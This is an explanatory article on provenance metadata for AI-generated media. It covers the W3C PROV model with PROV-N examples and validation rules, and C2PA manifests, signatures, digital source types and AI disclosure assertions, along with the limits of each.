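# Provenance Metadata for AI-Generated Content: C2PA, W3C PROV and Their Limits

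## What provenance metadata is

Provenance metadata records which camera or program made a digital file, which earlier files it was made from, how it was edited afterwards and who is responsible for it. It is usually stored inside the file itself. Photographers and news agencies have long used simple forms of it to track dates, captions and credits. Since about 2023, AI companies have also attached it to the images, videos and recordings their systems generate, so that people who later encounter a file can find out where it came from.

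The two most important standards here are PROV and C2PA. PROV is a general vocabulary for describing how something came about, whether a data set, a web page or a car. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. C2PA is a format for attaching signed records, publicly called Content Credentials, to media files. It is named after the industry group that writes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

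### A file's history and the truth of its content

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the central document of PROV, defines provenance as a record of who and what took part in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. C2PA uses the word more narrowly, for the history of a piece of digital content. Neither definition requires the content to be true, so provenance is different from authenticity in the everyday sense. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), summarizing their security analysis of C2PA in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, treat authenticity as whether the content truthfully represents events in the world.

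Provenance metadata can be accurate even when the caption on a picture is false. Suppose a photographer pays six people to lie in a street with stage blood on their clothes, and photographs them with a camera that writes a signed C2PA record of its model and the time. The photographer then posts the picture with a caption about a massacre. Anyone who checks the file will correctly learn that the signature is valid, that this model of camera took the picture at that time, and that nobody has altered the image since.

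A C2PA camera pointed at an AI-generated image will sign the resulting photograph like any other, and its record will contain nothing about AI, according to the *Frequently-asked questions* of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-run group that promotes C2PA. Some makers have partly addressed this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth check that distinguishes a three-dimensional subject from a flat picture on a screen, though a scene staged by actors in the street would still pass.

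A record can also be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes a record that credits a human author with an AI-generated image. The signature can still be valid if whoever controls the key signs a false record, because a signature shows only which key signed the record and that nobody has changed the record since.

An unaltered file can deceive, and an altered one need not be dishonest. Photo editors routinely crop pictures and correct their exposure, as Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out, and these edits change the file without making the scene any less true.

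C2PA accepts in its own explainer that provenance alone cannot settle whether content is accurate. The coalition's vocabulary makes this easy to miss, because the explainer defines "authenticity" as a property of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. The staged photograph is authentic in that sense. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers.

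A valid record gives the viewer somebody to hold responsible. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, concludes that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A reader who knows that a picture left a certain news agency in exactly this form can take the agency's reputation into account when judging it. PROV rests on similar reasoning. W3C observes that people may trust data from a respected independent organisation more than data from a lobby group. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that even when credentials or watermarks are recovered, the event and the caption still need corroboration from elsewhere.

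A missing record supports even weaker conclusions, because C2PA is optional, many tools do not write it and many services remove it. A file without a record may be a genuine photograph, an AI image or anything else. The Content Authenticity Initiative compares such a file to a box of cereal without a nutrition label. C2PA asks people not to distrust media merely because it lacks Content Credentials, but Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, warn that the absence of a record can still count against a file when systems use C2PA data to measure trust. They also stress that C2PA is not a detector. It reads information that somebody deliberately added, and does not search a picture for odd noise patterns or other traces that AI systems leave.

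### Why anyone can rewrite unsigned metadata

Metadata is data about data. For a photograph it might include the shutter speed, the date, the coordinates and the photographer's name. Cameras write most of the technical details in a format called Exif. News organisations add captions, credits and copyright notices in fields that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) defined. XMP, which Adobe created, is a more general container that can hold both kinds of information and others.

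These fields are normally stored in the file as unprotected, editable values. A person can open a holiday photograph in a free metadata editor, change the year from 2016 to 2026 and the coordinates from Lisbon to Kyiv, and save the file. The picture looks the same, and the file may keep no trace of the old values. They can also copy a real camera's Exif block into an AI-generated image. Young and colleagues class Exif and IPTC as non-secure metadata for this reason.

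In its first specification, C2PA said it aimed to fill a gap: creators had no secure way to attach even a statement of authorship. The new format supplements the old ones. A C2PA record can hold copies of Exif, IPTC and XMP values, and the record's signature then covers those copies. C2PA (2025) adds in a white paper that this lets a viewer attribute each piece of information to a particular party, which the older formats did not.

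### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The protection comes from three older inventions, each of which blocks a move that the previous one leaves open to a forger.

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, one of the functions that C2PA uses, turns a file of any practical size into 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. If one pixel changes, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. There are 2^256 possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so an accidental match is very unlikely. C2PA likens the file and its record to two puzzle pieces that fit only each other.

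A hash alone reveals only careless forgery, because someone who alters the picture can compute a new hash and replace the old one in the record.

A digital signature prevents that. The signer holds a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Call the record *r*; it includes the hash of the picture. The signer's software computes

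signature = Sign(private key, *r*)

and stores the result with the record. Anyone can then run

Verify(public key, *r*, signature)

which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly this *r*. The public key suffices for checking a signature and is useless for making one. If the forger now replaces the hash, *r* is different and the check fails.

The forger can still generate a new pair of keys, sign the altered record with the new private key and enclose the new public key. The check then succeeds because the two keys match. The viewer therefore also needs a certificate, a small file which states that a certain public key belongs to, say, a certain camera maker. It is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such statements before signing them. The viewer's software accepts the certificate if the authority is on its list of trusted authorities, or if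 a chain of further certificates leads back to one that is. Web browsers follow the same procedure when they open a secure site. C2PA uses the same certificate format, X.509, but keeps its own list of accepted authorities.

Checking a Content Credential means recomputing the picture's hash, verifying the signature over the record, and tracing the certificate back to an authority. A forger can still pass these checks by stealing a genuine private key or getting a genuine device to sign a false record. Anyone can also remove the whole record, which is even easier and leaves an ordinary file with nothing to check. This is why engineers call such records tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof.

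### Watermarks and fingerprints

A hash changes whenever the file does. This helps expose forgeries, but it also means the hash no longer matches after routine processing. A social media platform that shrinks a photograph to save bandwidth changes nearly every byte of it and often discards the metadata. Two other techniques still work after such changes.

A watermark is information embedded in the content itself. An encoder makes an invisible watermark by changing pixel values or sound samples too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder later finds the pattern. Young and colleagues distinguish fragile watermarks, which break at the slightest change and so reveal it, from robust ones, which can survive certain kinds of alteration. A watermark has little room for data, so it often holds only an identification number that software can use to look up a fuller record online.

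Software computes a fingerprint from the content's visible or audible features, without changing the file, so that similar files get similar fingerprints. A photograph and a half-size copy of it have unrelated cryptographic hashes but nearly the same fingerprint. (Starling Lab, however, calls the cryptographic hash itself a "digital fingerprint".) A fingerprint helps only if somebody has already stored it in a database with the record it leads to. Matches are approximate, so they can be wrong. C2PA recommends that a person review the results of a fingerprint search. Young and colleagues reject fingerprints as a way to get high-confidence results, though they see a use for them in manual forensic work.

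Signed metadata can describe an edit precisely but be lost in a screenshot, whereas a watermark carries less information but may survive long enough to lead back to the signed record, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues. Companies have begun to use the two together. OpenAI, for instance, pairs C2PA records with Google's SynthID watermark.

### How the two standards came about

W3C published PROV on 30 April 2013, long before AI-generated pictures were a public concern. Its contributors included people from universities, NASA, Oracle and the British government's legislation website. Different systems recorded the history of their data in different ways and could not easily read each other's records, so PROV gave them a common model into which each could translate its own. It describes a history in terms of things, the processes that use or make them, and the people or organisations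 responsible. The model itself does not prescribe a signature, and it is not specific to media files.

C2PA grew out of journalism and image editing. Kaye and Dixon trace it to Project Origin, which the BBC and Microsoft pursued from 2018, and the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe announced in November 2019 with The New York Times and Twitter. Microsoft's researchers wanted to let viewers confirm that a news video had arrived as the broadcaster sent it, while Adobe's group wanted a standard way to credit creators. Founders of both projects set up C2PA in February 2021 and released a draft specification that September. Version 1.0 followed in December 2021, although Kaye and Dixon date its publication to January 2022. The first consumer camera to write C2PA metadata, Leica's M11-P, appeared in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

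Disclosure of AI content was a later extension of C2PA, and it changes the incentives. A broadcaster that signs its own footage wants the audience to see the record, but someone who passes off an AI image as a photograph wants to delete it, and C2PA cannot prevent that. Kaye and Dixon report that some people who have implemented C2PA or assessed it for policy purposes suggest its goals have shifted as it took on more problems.

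The C2PA specification changes often, so criticism of it can become outdated. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed the identity of people and organisations from the core standard. Version 2.3 is dated 5 January 2026 (C2PA, 2026), and versions 2.4 and 2.5 followed in April and on 9 October. Kaye and Dixon worked mainly from version 2.1. Golaszewski and colleagues found flaws in versions 2.2 to 2.4, although version 2.3 had already adopted some of their suggestions. Not every manufacturer follows C2PA. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes a separate system that Apple announced in September 2026, in which the camera sensor signs the raw image data.

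Whatever its format, a record must get through several stages before it is useful to a viewer, and the losses at each stage multiply. In a hypothetical case where half of all AI images received a record, half of those kept it through upload, and one viewer in ten looked at it, the record would play a part in one viewing out of forty. Forgery also makes every record that reaches a viewer less useful, including the genuine ones. Assessing provenance metadata therefore requires evidence on four questions: whether cameras, editing programs and AI systems make a record, whether the record survives on its way to the viewer, whether someone can forge one that passes the checks, and whether anyone reads it.

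## The W3C PROV model

PROV mainly covers what goes into a provenance record. W3C published it as twelve documents. Four are Recommendations, which are standards W3C has endorsed. PROV-DM defines the model, PROV-N provides a human-readable notation, PROV-O adapts the model for linked data, and PROV-CONSTRAINTS sets the rules for a consistent record. The other eight are Notes, which W3C has not endorsed as standards. They include a primer, an XML format, a guide to publishing and finding records, and a mapping to Dublin Core, a common vocabulary for describing documents.

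### The three types and their relations

W3C defines an entity as "a physical, digital, conceptual, or other kind of thing with some fixed aspects". It can be a file, a mountain or an idea, and it may be imaginary. When a fixed aspect changes, the result is a different entity. If someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, the drive uses the entity "car in Boston" and produces the entity "car in Cambridge", although there is only one vehicle. Similarly, a picture and its cropped version are two entities because they have different dimensions.

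W3C defines an activity as a process that uses, changes or produces entities, such as editing a file, printing a book or driving a car. In PROV, nothing can be both an entity and an activity, because an entity exists in full at every moment of its lifetime, whereas an activity unfolds over time.

An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity or for what another agent does. PROV defines types for people, organisations and software agents (running software). An agent may also be an entity, so PROV can record its history too. For example, a record of how someone prepared a document can name the grammar checker as an agent and also give its vendor and version history.

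Six relations do most of the work of connecting these things:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(activity, entity) | The activity began to make use of the entity |
| wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity) | The activity finished producing the entity, which did not exist before |
| wasDerivedFrom(new entity, old entity) | Someone or something transformed or updated the old entity into the new one, or built the new one from it |
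| wasAttributedTo(entity, agent) | The agent bears some responsibility for the entity's existence |
| wasAssociatedWith(activity, agent) | The agent had a role in the activity |
| actedOnBehalfOf(delegate, responsible agent) | The delegate acted for the other agent, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome |

The relation names are in the past tense because a record describes what has happened. The first three relations point backwards in time, so a program can follow them from a finished file to its origins.

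One entity is derived from another only if the earlier entity influenced the later one. Use and generation alone don't establish this, because an activity can use something that contributes nothing to its product. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used that paint and generated the painting, but most people would not call the painting a derivation of that paint. PROV does not specify how much influence is enough, so whoever writes the record decides.

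### An AI-generated image in PROV-N

Suppose a user types a prompt, a company's model turns it into an image, and an editor at a magazine crops the image for publication. A PROV-N record of this can begin by naming everything involved:

```
entity(prompt, [prov:value="a lighthouse at dusk"])
entity(model)
entity(image)
entity(cropped)
activity(generating, 2026-11-03T10:00:00, 2026-11-03T10:00:12)
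activity(cropping, 2026-11-03T11:30:00, 2026-11-03T11:31:00)
agent(user, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(company, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(editor, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(magazine, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
```

The first word in each pair of parentheses is an identifier, which the rest of the record uses to refer to that item. The first four lines introduce the prompt, the model, the image and its cropped version. Square brackets hold optional details, here the text of the prompt. The two activity lines give start and end times, which show that the model took twelve seconds and the editor a minute. The last four lines introduce two people and two organisations. A complete file would also tie these identifiers to a web address, so that programs don't confuse this image with someone else's.

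The next lines describe how the image came about:

```
used(generating, prompt, -)
used(generating, model, -)
wasGeneratedBy(image, generating, 2026-11-03T10:00:12)
wasDerivedFrom(image, prompt)
wasAttributedTo(prompt, user)
wasAttributedTo(model, company)
wasAssociatedWith(generating, user, -)
wasAssociatedWith(generating, company, -)
```

The first two lines state that the generating activity used the prompt and the model. A hyphen marks a detail the author left out, which in these lines is the exact time of use. The third line gives the time when the image was complete. The fourth gives the record author's judgement that the image was derived from the prompt. Another author might add that the image was also derived from the model, or trace the model back to the photographs the company trained it on. All of these statements are optional in PROV.

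The two attribution lines make the user responsible for the prompt and the company for the model. Each implies that the agent took part in some activity that produced the entity, such as typing the prompt, without describing that activity. The last two lines give the user and the company a role in generating the image. The hyphen there means that no plan is given. In PROV, a plan is a set of steps that an agent intended to follow.

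The record ends with the crop:

```
used(cropping, image, -)
wasGeneratedBy(cropped, cropping, -)
wasDerivedFrom(cropped, image, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAssociatedWith(cropping, editor, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(editor, magazine, cropping)
```

The cropping activity used the image and produced the cropped version. The third line marks the derivation as a revision, meaning the new entity keeps substantial content from the old one. The fourth line records the editor's role in the cropping, and the fifth records that the editor did this work for the magazine. A program may infer from the fifth line that the magazine was also associated with the cropping.

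Anyone who has the record can start at `cropped`, follow the derivations to `image` and `prompt`, and find the people and organisations responsible at each step. Who is recorded as responsible depends on the record author's choices. Here the model is only an entity, so responsibility rests with the company and the user. If the author had also declared the running software an agent, the record could have attributed the image to the software, and it would have needed an `actedOnBehalfOf` line to connect the software to the company.

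### Bundles

No single party in this story saw everything. The company knows what its model did but not what happened at the magazine, and the editor cannot vouch for the prompt. PROV therefore lets an author group statements into a bundle, a named set of provenance statements that is itself an entity. Because it is an entity, it can have a provenance of its own:

```
entity(companylog, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
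wasAttributedTo(companylog, company)
entity(magazinelog, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(magazinelog, magazine)
bundle companylog
  // statements about generating the image
endBundle
bundle magazinelog
  // statements about cropping it
endBundle
```

The first four lines declare the two bundles and attribute one to each organisation. The rest holds their contents. A reader who trusts the company but doubts the magazine can rely on the first bundle and ignore the second. W3C illustrates this with one of its own technical reports, which has one history from its authors' point of view and another from that of W3C's publication process. A third party could merge two such bundles into a new one and record that it derived the new bundle from both.

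However, a bundle's attribution is also a PROV statement, so someone who invents a company log can also write the statement attributing it to the company.

### An account that contradicts itself

PROV-DM on its own permits illogical records, such as one in which an activity uses an entity before anything has produced it. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) sets out rules for detecting such cases. A record that follows these rules is valid, meaning roughly that it is logically consistent.

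Under the PROV rules, the example would still be valid if the magazine's record gave 09:00 as the start of the cropping, an hour before the company generated the image. The rules do not use clock times to put events in order, because different computers have different clocks, and some may be wrong or set to another time zone. A program may warn about the odd time, but it must not call the record invalid because of it.

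The order has to follow from the relations instead. Consider one additional line:

```
wasStartedBy(generating, cropped, cropping, -)
```

It means that the cropped picture, a product of the cropping activity, triggered the generation of the image. But the editor made the cropped picture from that same image, so the crop must have used the image before it existed. A validator, a program that checks the rules, can work this out without understanding anything about pictures. Write gen(*x*) for the moment when *x* was complete and start(*a*) for the moment when activity *a* began. The record then implies three things:

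1. A derived entity is newer than the entity it came from, so gen(image) < gen(cropped).
2. A trigger must exist by the time it starts an activity, so gen(cropped) ≤ start(generating).
3. An activity cannot produce anything before it starts, so start(generating) ≤ gen(image).

Together they give

gen(image) < gen(cropped) ≤ start(generating) ≤ gen(image),

and the image would have to be complete before it was complete. In general, the validator first adds the statements that the record implies, then draws an arrow from each event to every event that must not precede it. If the arrows form a loop and at least one of them means "strictly before", the record is invalid. Other rules catch different errors, for example an identifier that stands for both an entity and an activity.

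Deleting the derivation line, `wasDerivedFrom(cropped, image, ...)`, removes the first inequality and makes the record valid, even though it still contains the statement that the cropping activity used the image. The rules then allow the editor to have produced the cropped picture before opening the image. A forger can therefore avoid some contradictions by recording less.

The check also does not detect contradictions between bundles, because the rules treat each bundle separately. If the new line is in the company's bundle and the derivation is in the magazine's, the whole document is valid, although the two accounts cannot both be true. This is a serious limitation for media files, whose histories usually come from several parties. The documentation for prov, a Python library, describes this behavior as part of PROV's design, in which a record captures someone's account of what happened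 and two people may give conflicting accounts that are both valid.

De Nies recommends validation and permits programs to reject invalid records, but requires neither. A validator also cannot check a record against what happened. If the editor had written the prompt but the record named somebody else, the record would still satisfy every rule.

### Storing and finding a record

W3C designed PROV-N for people to read, and programs often use other formats for the same statements. PROV-O expresses them in RDF, a W3C format that breaks information into short statements of subject, relation and object. The line about the generation of the image becomes

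```
:image prov:wasGeneratedBy :generating .
```

Records in this form can link to other data on the web, and programs can search them with SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF. PROV-XML stores the statements in XML. PROV-JSON is not one of the twelve W3C documents, but many tools use it because JSON is compact and easy for web software to process. Open Provenance's *PROV-JSON* specification describes the format as intended for handling provenance on the user's side, for instance in a browser. A newer variant, PROV-JSONLD, was submitted to W3C in 2024, and *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) cites it.

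A PROV record often sits in a separate place from the thing it describes, so a reader needs a way to find it. Moreau, Hartig and colleagues (2013), in *PROV-AQ*, describe three places for a link:

- **The server's reply.** When a browser requests a file, the server sends a few lines of technical information along with it. One of them can give the address of the provenance record.
- **An HTML page.** The link sits in the head of the page, which browsers do not display.
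- **An RDF document.** The link is one more statement in the document.

In each case, a second address can specify which entity in the record corresponds to the file. This matters for content that changes. A weather page, for example, has a different history every day, so its record must distinguish today's forecast from the page in general.

Only the first method suits an ordinary JPEG, which is neither HTML nor RDF, and it puts the link in the server's reply rather than in the picture. If someone saves the lighthouse picture and emails it to a friend, the friend receives it without the link. The friend could still use a query service, a database that returns the provenance of a given address, but would need to know where the service is and which address it lists the picture under.

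Publishers usually do not know what others later do with their files. PROV-AQ describes a way to inform them, called a "pingback". The magazine could send the company the address of its own record about the crop, and the company could store that address, publish it or ignore it. Spammers could also send addresses, and Moreau and colleagues admit that they have no easy solution to this.

### What PROV leaves out

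PROV has no built-in signature. Moreau and colleagues state that a provenance record is not guaranteed to be correct, and they leave users to decide how far to trust it, for example by checking the website that supplies it or an accompanying digital signature. They recommend fetching records over encrypted connections, which stop outsiders from changing a record on its way to the reader but do not protect against a record that is already false on the server.

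Developers can sign PROV files with general-purpose tools, but a signature covers an exact sequence of bytes. PROV treats two records as equivalent if they contain the same statements in a different order. A program can therefore reorder a record without changing its meaning and still break its signature, unless the signer and the checker have agreed on a fixed order.

There is also no binding between a record and the bytes of a file. PROV refers to an entity by its identifier, and two entities count as the same if their identifiers match. If someone replaces the lighthouse picture with a photograph of a riot and keeps the address, the record does not change and now describes the wrong picture. An author could add the picture's hash as an extra detail:

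```
entity(image, [sha256="..."])
```

A PROV record can include a file's hash, but W3C does not define the meaning of attributes from outside the PROV vocabulary, so PROV does not require programs to check that the hash matches the file.

PROV also has no list of parties whose records a reader should accept. The identifier `company` is just a name, and the model provides no way to check that the company wrote anything. C2PA adds a signature, a binding to the file and a trust list.

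These omissions are reasonable in a laboratory or company that controls its own databases, where the main danger is losing track of what happened, but they matter much more when a stranger supplies both an image and its provenance record.

### Who uses PROV

*W3C's PROV Implementation Report* (2013) lists 66 implementations: 41 applications, programming tools or online services, 13 vocabularies that extend PROV, nine data sets or vocabularies that use it, and three validators. The implementations include an Oracle product for controlling business transactions, statistics from the OECD, and DBpedia, which publishes facts from Wikipedia as structured data. More than 40 implementations used PROV-O, and 12 used PROV-N. The numbers come from surveys that developers filled in about their own software.

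PROV's main purpose was to let programs exchange records, but there was less evidence that they could. The report documents eight pairs of implementations in which one read the other's output, and in six of them the reader was a validator. W3C also acknowledged that the constraints take substantial effort to implement, although the three validators implemented them in three quite different programming languages. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides describe one of these validators, ProvValidator, as an online service that anyone can use.

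Scientific computing is one of PROV's main uses. A scientific workflow is a chain of computing steps, such as cleaning measurements, running a simulation and plotting the result. If the plot looks wrong, researchers want to know which data and which version of each program produced it. Taverna, a system for running such workflows, was already on W3C's list in 2013. Later projects added terms to PROV. ProvONE, for example, describes the structure of workflows, and PROV-DfA records what people do when they intervene in a running workflow.

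Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem. Training a model involves many runs with different data and settings, and most popular tools save the details in their own formats, according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025). That makes it hard to share records or combine tools. MLflow2PROV translates experiments from MLflow, a widely used tracking program, into a PROV record that also includes the history of the source code. The library in *yProv4ML* (2025) instead writes PROV from the start, saving information from a training process as PROV-JSON. In the lighthouse example, such a file would extend the history back beyond `model`. It would not yet show how much each training image contributed, which the library's developers list as future work.

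AI agents, meaning programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, are harder to record because they choose their next step as they go. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover them, placing them within PROV's broader category of agent. Each call to a language model is an activity that uses two entities, a prompt and a description of the model with its settings. The call generates a third entity, the response, which the record attributes to the AI agent. When the agent then uses a tool based on that response, the relation `wasInformedBy` connects the two activities, which means that one used something the other produced.

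Flowcept, an open-source system for recording provenance, implements this. A programmer adds one line above the function that defines a tool and wraps the language model in a small piece of code, and Flowcept automatically captures the inputs, outputs, prompts and responses. It was tested on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer of the part, a physics simulation predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer, and another program scores them. An AI agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one. Each decision affects the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one invented number could spoil every layer above it. With the combined record, an engineer can start at a faulty layer and trace the error back to the prompt and data behind it.

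Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The record shows what went into the language model and what came out, so it can reveal where an error entered but not why the model made it.

Two works from 2026 identify things that PROV's vocabulary cannot express directly. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey, finds that PROV's terms for using, generating and deriving carry over to AI agents unchanged, while others, such as the one for triggering an activity, need a stricter meaning. It also adds two relations that PROV lacks, "support" and "contradict". If an agent reads a web page and then writes a claim, PROV can record that the agent used the page, but not that the page supports the claim. Establishing support requires comparing the meaning of the page with that of the claim.

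*LLMography* (2026), a paper on documenting AI use in education and elsewhere, points out that general provenance models do not specify how to record corrections, accepted suggestions or rejected alternatives. If a user generates twenty images of a lighthouse and keeps only the last, PROV can describe all twenty as entities, but it has no standard term for a rejected one, so two programs would probably record the same session differently.

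Most of this work is about what software can do with PROV. W3C's report counted the terms that programs could write and read, and the printer experiment concerned questions engineers might ask about a manufacturing process. Neither tested whether the public can understand a PROV record. Flowcept includes a chat window for asking about a record in ordinary language, but it is meant for people who run workflows, not for someone wondering where a picture in a news feed came from.

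## What a C2PA manifest records

C2PA describes the history of a media file in signed records called manifests. Each time a C2PA-enabled program makes or changes a file, it can write a new manifest that refers to the earlier ones. A manifest consists of assertions, which are single statements about the file; a claim, which lists the assertions with their hashes; and a signature over the claim. Version 2.3 of the specification describes these parts in detail. Version 2.4 added an assertion about AI models, and some details may have changed again in version 2.5.

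### Assertions, claim and signature

In C2PA, the claim generator is the camera, program or online service that writes a manifest. For a photograph, a camera might write one assertion with its model and settings, another with a thumbnail and a third with the hash of the file. Every assertion has a label. Labels that C2PA defines begin with `c2pa`, as in `c2pa.metadata`, and other organisations can define their own under their web domain. If a manifest contains several assertions of the same type, the claim generator numbers the extra ones, as in `c2pa.metadata__1`.

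The claim works like a signed table of contents. Suppose an editor has combined an AI-generated lighthouse with a photograph of a harbour. Part of the claim for the combined picture could look like this, with shortened addresses and hashes:

```
{
  "instanceID": "harbour-composite-01",
  "claim_generator_info": { "name": "Example Editor", "version": "2.0" },
  "alg": "sha256",
  "signature": "self#jumbf=c2pa.signature",
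  "created_assertions": [
    { "url": "…/c2pa.actions.v2",       "hash": "Kq3…" },
    { "url": "…/c2pa.ingredient.v3",    "hash": "8dV…" },
    { "url": "…/c2pa.ingredient.v3__1", "hash": "t0P…" },
    { "url": "…/c2pa.hash.data",        "hash": "U9G…" }
  ],
  "gathered_assertions": [
    { "url": "…/c2pa.metadata",         "hash": "Yza…" }
  ]
}
```

Each `url` gives the location of an assertion inside the manifest, and each `hash` is the SHA-256 hash of that assertion. The claim generator first hashes the assertions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and writes the results into the claim:

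claim = (…, H(*a*₁), H(*a*₂), …, H(*a*ₙ))

One signature over the claim protects every assertion, because the claim contains a hash of each. A forger who changes a date in the actions assertion would also have to update that assertion's hash in the claim, which would break the signature. The `c2pa.hash.data` assertion contains a hash of the picture file, so the signature also protects the pixels. This is called a hard binding, and every standard manifest has exactly one.

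A manifest store holds a file's manifests. The newest comes last, and C2PA calls it the active manifest. Programs usually embed the store in the file but can also save it separately, for instance online.

### What the signer vouches for

The claim above has two lists of assertions because the signer does not vouch for all of them. C2PA attributes everything under `created_assertions` to the signer. The claim generator received the entries under `gathered_assertions` from elsewhere, for example from a person who typed them in. The signature protects both lists from later changes, but for the gathered entries it shows only that the signer passed them on in this form.

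A photograph's Exif data can include location coordinates. The signer is not responsible for the accuracy of those fields, even if the hard binding covers them. But if the claim generator copies the coordinates into a metadata assertion and puts it under `created_assertions`, the signer is asserting that location. A camera with its own satellite receiver has grounds to do that. An editing program that finds the coordinates in an old file cannot check them, so it should put them under `gathered_assertions`.

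C2PA introduced the two lists in version 2.0. Since version 2.3, claim generators may also put actions in the gathered list, so a manifest can include a picture's edit history without the signer vouching for it. A viewer who sees only "valid signature" cannot tell whether the signer vouches for that history.

### Actions and digital source types

The manifest's actions assertion describes what happened to the file. Its first action must be either `c2pa.created`, which means that the program made something new, such as an image from a text prompt, or `c2pa.opened`, which means that it started from an existing file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* repeats this rule for developers. Further actions can follow, including `c2pa.edited` for a change and `c2pa.placed` for inserting another file.

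For an AI-generated lighthouse, the assertion could be as short as this:

```
"c2pa.actions.v2": {
  "actions": [
    {
      "action": "c2pa.created",
      "when": "2026-11-03T10:00:12Z",
      "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Image Model", "version": "3.5" },
      "digitalSourceType": "…/digitalsourcetype/trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
    }
  ]
}
```

The last field, the digital source type, is the main signal that AI was involved. Its values come from an IPTC vocabulary, and each is a web address that software can recognise. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a white paper based on version 2.4, explains four of them:

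| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A trained model created the whole file, without existing media as its main input |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Someone used a generative model to add to, correct or enhance the file |
| `compositeSynthetic` | The file combines several elements, and at least one comes from generative AI |
| `humanEdits` | A person made the edit |

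These categories overlap. The harbour picture with the lighthouse fits both `compositeSynthetic` and `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`, for which C2PA gives the example of a photograph combined with AI imagery. The white paper's example of placing an AI image in another picture instead attaches `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` to the `placed` action, presumably to describe the inserted element rather than the finished picture.

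The white paper is also inconsistent about AI edits. Its example of enhancing an existing file with AI uses `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, while its example of removing a tree from a photograph uses `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. A platform whose software treated every `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` value as a sign that the whole file was synthetic would put the wrong AI label on the harbour picture and the enhanced file. To avoid this, the software has to check which action the value belongs to.

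An action can also specify which part of a file it affected. In the tree example, the manifest marks a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, which a viewing program could outline on the screen. For video, a claim generator can combine an area with a time span, for example to mark a face that AI replaced between seconds 32.5 and 47. For documents, it can name paragraphs. C2PA recommends recording such regions but does not require it, because some editing programs do not work with clearly defined areas.

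A manifest's list of actions may be incomplete. Version 2.3 recommends that claim generators declare whether they have included every action. Without that declaration, a manifest that lists only a crop does not show that cropping was the only change.

### Ingredients

An ingredient is an earlier file, or some other input, that went into the present one. Each has its own assertion, which describes its relationship to the new file in one of three ways:

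- **`parentOf`**: the program opened this file and then worked on it. The manifest must contain a matching `opened` action.
- **`componentOf`**: the program inserted this file into another one. This requires a `placed` action.
- **`inputTo`**: a computation, such as an AI model, used this as input. No particular action has to accompany it.

If the ingredient has its own manifest, the ingredient assertion gives that manifest's identifier (the prefix `urn:c2pa:` followed by a long random number) and hashes of the manifest and its signature. The claim generator should also copy the ingredient's manifest into the new file's manifest store, so that a viewer can read the whole history without searching for it.

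Many ingredients have no manifest. For these, a validator reports `ingredient.unknownProvenance` but does not treat the missing manifest as an error. The signer can still declare the ingredient's digital source type, as an editing program might after an AI tool returns an image without a manifest. Only the signer vouches for this declaration, because there is no earlier signature to check. Validation fails if an ingredient assertion contains both a declared source type and a reference to a manifest.

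An AI service can use `inputTo` to record what C2PA calls the generation recipe: the prompt, reference images, the random seed and settings such as the number of processing steps. Each becomes a separate ingredient, and the prompt text can go into the manifest itself. People sometimes put private information in prompts, so C2PA tells claim generators to get the writer's consent before including them.

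The same relationship can point to the data a company used to train its model, identified by file hashes. C2PA presents this as a verifiable link between an image and a training set. A viewer with the data could check it against the hashes, but a match would not prove that the company had trained the model on it.

### The AI disclosure assertion

The digital source type shows that a model was involved but does not identify it. Version 2.4 added `c2pa.ai-disclosure` for that purpose:

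```
"c2pa.ai-disclosure": {
  "modelType": "c2pa.types.model.huggingface.transformers",
  "modelName": "Example Image Model 3.5",
  "modelIdentifier": "https://example.org/models/image-3.5",
  "contentProfile": { "humanOversightLevel": "prompt_guided" }
}
```

The only mandatory field in the assertion is the model type, so an AI service can comply without naming its model. The assertion must be linked to an action or an ingredient, which shows what the model was used for. It can also give the scientific field of the content, using the subject categories of the preprint server arXiv.

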